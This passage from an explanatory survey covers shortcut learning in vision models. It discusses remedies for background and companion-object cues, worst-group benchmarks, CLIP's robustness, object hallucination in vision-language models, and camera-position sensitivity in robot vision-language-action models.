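A network could avoid the first penalty by moving both maps to irrelevant parts of the picture, so a second penalty keeps them close to the maps of an ordinary network. The method does not require anyone to mark where the objects are.

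The second remedy splits the features before the last layer into two random halves. When a skateboard appears without a person, training replaces the second half with its recent average and leaves that half's weights unchanged, so the network has to learn to recognise the skateboard from the first half. All other pictures train both halves, so the network can still learn that riders go with skateboards. Because pictures of an object without a person are rare, training gives them more weight, by the square root of the ratio of pictures with a person to pictures without one. For skis this is $\sqrt{2209/29}$, or about 9. The trained classifier uses both halves for every picture, so it doesn't need to be told whether a person is present.

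The table gives the average precision out of 100 for the 20 objects.

| Training | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Pictures of both together removed | 28.4 | 28.7 |
| Tenfold weight for objects alone | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Less overlap between maps | 26.4 | 64.9 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

Splitting the features improved recognition of objects that appeared alone, by 24.2 points for skis and 19.5 for skateboards, and barely reduced performance elsewhere. On a separate set of unusual scenes, such as a dog riding a bike, the method scored 52.1, compared with 42.0 for standard training, although that set included only three of the 20 objects.

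Giving lone objects ten times the weight did slightly better on them but lost 5.4 points when the companion was present. A smaller weight might have been a good compromise, but Singh and colleagues report only one. Their own method also gives lone objects extra weight, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the split. It also doesn't separate the two reasons lone skateboards are hard to recognize. The reserved half may have learned new camera angles as much as it learned to recognize skateboards without people.

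The weaker result for the maps fits the earlier caution about bright patches, since separating the maps doesn't necessarily separate the evidence the network uses. The idea is still in use. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the maps for rare classes drift away from those of a network trained on balanced data. Their method trains each rare class's map to resemble the maps of common classes to which the network gives a high probability for the same picture. They report consistent gains in accuracy, but using the maps to measure reliance on the background has the same weakness.

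### Average and worst-group results

The first four rows below come from Kirichenko and colleagues, who took the figures for group DRO and Just Train Twice from the original papers. The last two come from *SAGE* (2026), which presents a generative method that uses no cue labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
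| Standard training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| Standard training, in *SAGE* | 90.8% | 73.2% | 95.5% | 44.6% |
| *SAGE* | 93.5% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 85.7% |

The methods greatly improve accuracy on the worst group but usually lower average accuracy by a few points. *SAGE* seems to raise the average on Waterbirds too, but probably because of how the average was calculated. Half of each kind of bird in the test set is on the "wrong" background. Most researchers correct for this by weighting each group by its share of the training set. Without this weighting, any method that helps the groups that are rare in training will also raise the average.

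Results for standard training vary almost as much as results for the different methods do. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 settings for every method and used cue labels to choose the best. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images and text, training over 10,000 models. The table gives their worst-group results for training and tuning without cue labels. In this setting, methods that normally balance groups balance classes instead.

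| Method | Waterbirds, tuned with cue labels | CelebA, tuned with cue labels | Waterbirds, no cue labels | CelebA, no cue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6% | 84.3% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | | |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 73.1% | 68.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | | | 89.0% | 73.7% |

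With careful tuning, standard training matched Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and beat it on CelebA. Subsampling did about as well as group DRO on both datasets, even though it used only 224 Waterbirds pictures, and each pass through the data took about an eighth of the time. This is strong evidence that complex methods add little to simple balancing on these two tests. (Group DRO was clearly better on one of the text datasets.)

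Last-layer retraining looks very effective in the third column of figures, but it probably had an unfair advantage on Waterbirds. In the validation set, which researchers use for tuning, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, as in the test set. Retraining on those pictures removes the background cue even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

Comparisons between papers are even riskier. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs, *SAGE* reports 64.2% for standard training and 79.1% for its own method. Yang and colleagues got 82.1% with standard training, though the two papers may have used different versions of the dataset.

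### Tuning with labels that a developer may not have

Every method has settings to choose, such as how long to train. When Liu and colleagues chose them by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. The method needs no cue labels for its training pictures, but its good results depended on using such labels to tune the settings. A few labels can be enough, since the Waterbirds result held up with 119 labelled validation pictures, though it fell to 76.0% with about half as many.

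Yang and colleagues found that settings can be chosen without cue labels by picking those that give the best accuracy on the worst *class*. Across six datasets, this scored an average of 1.8 points below the best possible choice, while choosing by overall accuracy scored 15.0 points below it.

The substitute probably works best when the worst group belongs to a rare class, as blond men and waterbirds on land do. It would fail for the hydrants and pumps, because a classifier that follows the background is more accurate on both classes than one that follows the shape when the validation pictures have the usual mix of backgrounds.

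Cue labels don't solve the problem if the validation set is as skewed as the training set, as it would be after an ordinary random split. If 1.2% of the 1,199 validation pictures in Waterbirds showed waterbirds on land, that group would have 14 pictures, and one extra mistake would change its accuracy by 7 points. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to avoid this and warned that tuning would be harder in practice.

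Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods with little data and a skewed validation set. They found tuning unreliable because it depended on very few unusual pictures. An automatic tool for finding the groups also worked poorly when those groups were very small. The most consistent method adds edited pictures to the training set, which suggests that changing the data may work better than reweighting it when unusual pictures are scarce. Bender helped to devise that method, so other researchers need to confirm the result.

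### What these tests leave out

Waterbirds was still a standard test in 2026, for instance in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), but it has only two classes and one known cue, the background, which researchers added by pasting birds onto new scenes. A real dataset may contain many cues, and the UrbanCars experiments showed that balancing one can lead a classifier to rely on another. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore good evidence that a method can suppress a cue someone has already identified, but weak evidence that it would make an ordinary classifier reliable.

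A model can also have high worst-group accuracy and still raise many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, for the class where precision was worst. The imbalance in CelebA's training set, which has 1,387 blond men and 66,874 other men, shows why. A model with standard training recognised 47.2% of blond men and wrongly called 0.7% of other men blond. At those rates, about 58% of the men it called blond would be blond. A classifier that classified 90% of each group correctly would have a much better worst-group score, but only about 16% of the men it called blond would be blond. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

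Reweighting also needs at least a few exceptions. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matches the bird. Standard training scored 46.4% on the worst group. Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to pictures on which a deliberately biased network does poorly, scored 61.5%. It scored 79.1% when 5% of the pictures were exceptions.

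The same limit applies to camera angles. If a company's photographs never show a hydrant from above, there is no rare group to give more weight to. The company would have to add such pictures or start from a network already trained on them. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the final classifier improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1% over standard training on datasets with spurious cues, but lowered it by 0.4% on datasets whose test pictures include settings missing from training.

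## Have larger datasets and vision-language models solved the problem?

The water company could start from CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images, over 300 times as many as the common version of ImageNet contains. Many models that now answer questions about images use a vision encoder trained in a similar way.

### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of a vision encoder and a second network that turns captions into lists of numbers. Training takes a batch of image-caption pairs and measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The penalty for image $i$ is small when its own caption is the most similar one:

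$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how much differences in similarity count, and a corresponding penalty trains CLIP to match each caption to its own image. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a fire hydrant" and "a photo of a parking meter" and chooses the most similar phrase.

Suppose a batch has 1,000 captions, ten of which describe things found on streets. A model that can't tell any of the captions apart has a penalty of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ for the hydrant picture. A model that recognises streets but no objects narrows the choice to ten captions, which lowers the penalty by two thirds, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. To remove the rest, the model has to tell the hydrant from the other nine things.

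Captions also mention settings that class labels leave out. A model trained on the caption "hydrant in the snow" might learn to distinguish the hydrant from the snow. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested this by fine-tuning CLIP, which means training the existing model further on a smaller dataset. Their dataset had nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds, with each kind paired with a particular colour 80% of the time. Training on captions that named both the object and the colour did not make the model meaningfully more robust to colour changes than ordinary training on labels did.

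The same researchers prove that a simplified version of CLIP will match backgrounds to object names if the background almost always fits the object and gives a stronger signal than the object does. The proof shows that CLIP's approach doesn't guarantee protection against learning background cues, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is on the web.

Captions can also introduce new cues. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 cases in which parts of CLIP responded to the wrong thing, including words with two meanings, such as "crane", and text printed in the image. CLIP resisted misleading visual cues better than simple classifiers trained on labels, but did much worse with ambiguous words and printed text. Captions often repeat the words on a sign or package, so reading that text probably helps a model during training. CLIP-like encoders also retain more traces of the camera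 and file than most other encoders.

### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

On the 2019 recreation of ImageNet's test set, models trained on ImageNet typically lose 12 percentage points of accuracy, while CLIP loses 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tried to find out why. More accurate models usually do better on shifted tests anyway, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which is the accuracy beyond what one would expect from a model's ordinary score:

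$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many ImageNet models. If the curve predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet will score 63% on the shifted test, but the model scores 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

The researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained one network on the pictures and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same pictures with ordinary labels. The network trained on text was about as robust as an ordinary ImageNet model of the same accuracy, so captions alone did not improve robustness. In another experiment, they used 15 million Flickr pictures and searched the captions only for class names. A network trained this way, without any language model, did about as well as one trained like CLIP.

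Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images. Dataset size doesn't explain it, because earlier studies found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

The first experiment is limited by its weak networks, the best of which got only 31.5% of ImageNet's test pictures right with captions. The second used far more pictures and supports the same conclusion. However, most of the shifted tests contain images such as sketches, artworks or a new sample of web photographs. Only ObjectNet deliberately varies viewpoints and backgrounds, so a model with a high average on these tests can still rely on typical viewpoints or backgrounds.

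### Polar bears on grass

Wang and colleagues suspected that such tests make CLIP look better than it is because researchers designed them around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's own weaknesses. They collected photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they compared a CLIP model's accuracy on different backgrounds and kept the animal if accuracy varied by more than 5 points. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy formed the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest formed the hard group. The dataset contains 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

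The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. The table shows the overall results for several models, which all chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are transformers of similar size, but ViT-B/16 divides the picture into smaller pieces.

| Model | Training images | Easy group | Hard group | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
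| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Filtered web images, 2 billion | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14, much larger | Filtered web images, 5 billion | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |

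Using five times as many images from the same source hardly reduced the drop. Larger models and better-filtered images helped more, which fits the earlier finding that variety and selection matter more than quantity.

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues than CLIP models. But they chose the groups by looking at CLIP's errors, so their comparison is biased against CLIP, just as the tests they criticise are biased against ImageNet models. A fairer comparison is between two ViT-B/16 models, one trained on filtered web images and the other on ImageNet. Both scored 85.0% on the easy group, and they were only 4.4 points apart on the hard group. Given how the groups were chosen, these results are weak evidence that CLIP is generally less robust, but better evidence that web-scale training hasn't removed the problem.

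### How much of the drop is due to the background?

The easy and hard photographs may differ in more than the background. CLIP recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden by branches.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal by grouping similar regions of each picture, hiding one group at a time and recording how much the picture's similarity to the predicted name fell. It counted an error as a background error if the most important regions were in the background. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background errors. By this measure, the background explains about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the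 two error rates. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

This probably underestimates the effect of the background. When CLIP gives "polar bear" and "brown bear" similar scores, the grass may determine which label scores higher, even though the bear itself contributes most to the score. The method would count that as a confusion between similar animals.

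*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also suggests that the background is only part of the explanation. It used a method that isolates the animal before CLIP classifies it, but the gaps between the groups stayed at about 10 and 6 points for two of the better CLIP models. However, CLIP does use the background when that is all that changes. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset when they were shown on water, and 70.1% of the same birds on land.

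Agarwal and colleagues also built a test, COVAR, that varies one thing at a time. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach and a kitchen, then changed the size, angle or position of each object. The best of 18 CLIP-like models got 65.2% right when only the background had changed, 61.7% when the picture was also rotated, 39.3% when the object's size also changed and 36.7% when the viewpoint also changed. Poor image editing may explain some of these drops in accuracy.

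Changing the object's size roughly doubled the share of errors that Agarwal and colleagues attributed to the background, from 15.9% to 30.4% for the best model. This agrees with Fatima and colleagues' finding that small objects make classifiers rely more on what surrounds them. Changing the viewpoint left the share almost the same, which suggests that better handling of backgrounds wouldn't solve the problem of unfamiliar angles.

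### Objects that models miss or imagine

A model that answers questions in words can miss a hydrant in a warehouse or report one on a street that has none. Hosseini and colleagues measured both errors across many kinds of object. The table compares their COCO averages for photographs that strongly show the most influential cue and photographs that show it least.

| Model | Object found, strong cue | Object found, weak cue | Absent object reported, strong cue | Absent object reported, weak cue |
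|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2024) | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2 (2024) | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

Qwen3.5, a 2026 model from Alibaba, did best on all four measures. But on 100 ImageNet classes with known spurious cues, its recognition fell by 13.8 points without the cue, compared with 6.7 for the older Qwen2-VL. It also reported absent objects more often when the cue was present (18.8% against 12.1%). The researchers warn that these results can't be used to rank the models, but the results are a reason not to assume that every new model relies less on context.

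Telling the models about the problem didn't help much. When the researchers named the strongest cue in the question, Qwen2-VL reported absent objects less often with the cue present (4.8% instead of 9.5%), but it also found fewer real objects when the cue was weak (88.9% instead of 91.9%). It had mainly become more reluctant to answer "yes". Telling LLaVA, another model, to focus on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds made it find more objects but also report absent ones almost twice as often.

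The cause may lie partly in the vision encoder. Simple classifiers trained on an encoder's output, with no language model, did about 6 points worse without the cue, much like Qwen2-VL on the same pictures, though they could also have learned the cues from their own training photographs. If the encoder represents a hydrant poorly when there is no street around it, rewording the question can't restore the missing information.

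GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, also had trouble with unexpected objects. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 2,000 yes-or-no questions about photographs from COCO. Half were about objects that were present but unexpected, such as a train in an office, and the rest were about absent objects that would fit the scene, such as a ball on a baseball field. GPT-5 found 70.9% of the objects that were present and, judging by its overall share of "yes" answers, wrongly reported seeing about 13% of the absent ones.

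The test selects small objects, so Li and colleagues compared GPT-5's results with those on an older test of more expected objects, grouping both by object size.

| Size of the object | Found in the older test | Found in the test of unexpected objects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Medium | 88.5% | 71.7% |
| Large | 94.3% | 84.3% |

GPT-5 did worse at every size, by 10 to 17 points, so small size doesn't explain the whole result. But the test may be unusually hard for GPT-5 because the researchers used GPT-5 itself to decide which objects were unexpected. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller open model, did slightly better overall.

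Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions, rewarding correct answers. Its false reports fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, but the share of present objects it found rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%. It seems to be easier for a model to learn not to assume that an expected object is present than to learn to see an object in an unusual setting, such as a train in an office.

### Unusual views and models tested in 2026

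*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test published in August 2026, includes an example in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro incorrectly identified a teddy bear in an image of a bedroom that had none. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly. The researchers suggest that the bed and bedroom caused the error. One selected example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a stronger model can make a mistake that a weaker one from the same company avoids.

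*Beyond What Meets the Eye* (2026) describes models that pick out visual details to support a mistaken expectation, and models that misjudge the orientation of objects. In one picture, a model missed a cat in the background and mistook its ear for the fur of a cat in front. Such errors become more likely when a task involves several pictures. *What's in Common?* (2025) tested models on naming the objects that two or more scenes shared, and nearly all the models reported absent objects more often than when they saw one scene.

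*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3, by altering pictures in 49 ways and asking general questions about them. Flipping a picture upside down, which creates an unusual view, lowered accuracy more than 39 of 42 severe alterations, such as heavy noise. Making pictures much darker lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. Some questions ask about text or spatial relations, which flipping would make harder for people too, so the result doesn't directly measure object recognition.

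*Seeing Across Views* (Feng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real changes of viewpoint, using pictures of robot workspaces taken by two or more cameras. In one task, the model had to find the same object in a second view. GPT-5 got 29.0% right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.5%, compared with 95.0% for people and about 20% for guessing. Both models date from 2025, so these scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. The task also doesn't directly test classification, because a model could confuse two similar cups and still recognize both as cups.

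These later tests showed weaknesses with unusual views, but none repeated the task of naming single objects from many angles. It is therefore hard to tell whether Gemini 1.5 Flash's near-human result on rotated objects in 2024 holds more generally.

### When the camera moves

Controlling a robot is a harder test of visual understanding. Developers often train a vision-language model on recordings of robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of particular tasks. The resulting vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup" and outputs arm movements.

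*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such models in simulation, changing one thing at a time. The table gives the success rates of the six that succeeded more than 90% of the time before any changes. In the camera test, the researchers moved the external camera pointed at the robot, but not the camera on its wrist.

| Model | Nothing changed | Camera moved | Table and background textures changed |
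|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all four sets of tasks | 97.6% | 57.9% | 83.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 90.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 80.0% |

Moving the camera lowered three of the six models from over 90% to below 30%, and the other three to just under 60%. A wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT greatly, presumably because its close view of the object did not change.

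These models coped much better with new backgrounds, which is the opposite of what the results for image classifiers might suggest. A background that stays the same in every demonstration can't help a model decide where to move, just as a pavement that appears in every photograph can't help a classifier identify a hydrant. A fixed camera does help, because it makes an object's position in the picture an exact guide to its position on the table.

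Suppose that the outside camera stands at position $c$ and has focal length $f$, and that an object at position $X$ is at distance $Z$. The object then appears in the picture at

$$u = \frac{f\,(X-c)}{Z}$$

A model can learn to reach for $\hat{X} = c + Zu/f$, which is right in every demonstration. If someone moves the camera sideways by $d$ and the model keeps using the old $c$, it will reach for $X - d$, so a 3-centimetre shift makes it miss by 3 centimetres. A model that tracked its own hand could correct the error while reaching, but a model can fit demonstrations from one fixed camera without learning to do this.

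Other results suggest that the models had memorised much of their task. Several handled extra objects on the table well but often failed when the target was in a new place. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, the models' success rate fell almost to zero, and they tended to repeat the movement they had learned.

### How fine-tuning brings the cues back

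Training on web data gives a model many useful features, but fine-tuning only optimises for lower error on the new examples. If a company fine-tunes CLIP on pictures of upright hydrants on pavements, the model's error on those pictures won't rise if it stops recognising hydrants from above. The bright and dark photographs in the tank re-enactment had a similar effect. Fang and colleagues cite a study by Andreassen and colleagues in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning.

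In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found the same sensitivity in newer robot models. In one case, moving the wrist camera by 3 centimetres halved the success rate. They compared two remedies for π0.5, a successor to π0. The first fine-tunes the model on demonstrations redrawn from many camera positions. The second leaves the model unchanged and uses another network to convert each new picture into the original camera view. The table gives success rates after the outside camera moved.

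| Method | Small move | Medium move | Large move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.4% | 72.2% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuning on many views | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Redrawing the old view | 96.4% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

Both remedies largely solved the problem in simulation, even when the camera moved by up to 15 centimetres and turned by up to 60 degrees. Fine-tuning on many views lowered the success rate somewhat when the camera had hardly moved, and it required redrawing the demonstrations and training the model again. Redrawing the old view avoids retraining the robot model, but it requires the exact positions of both the old and new cameras.
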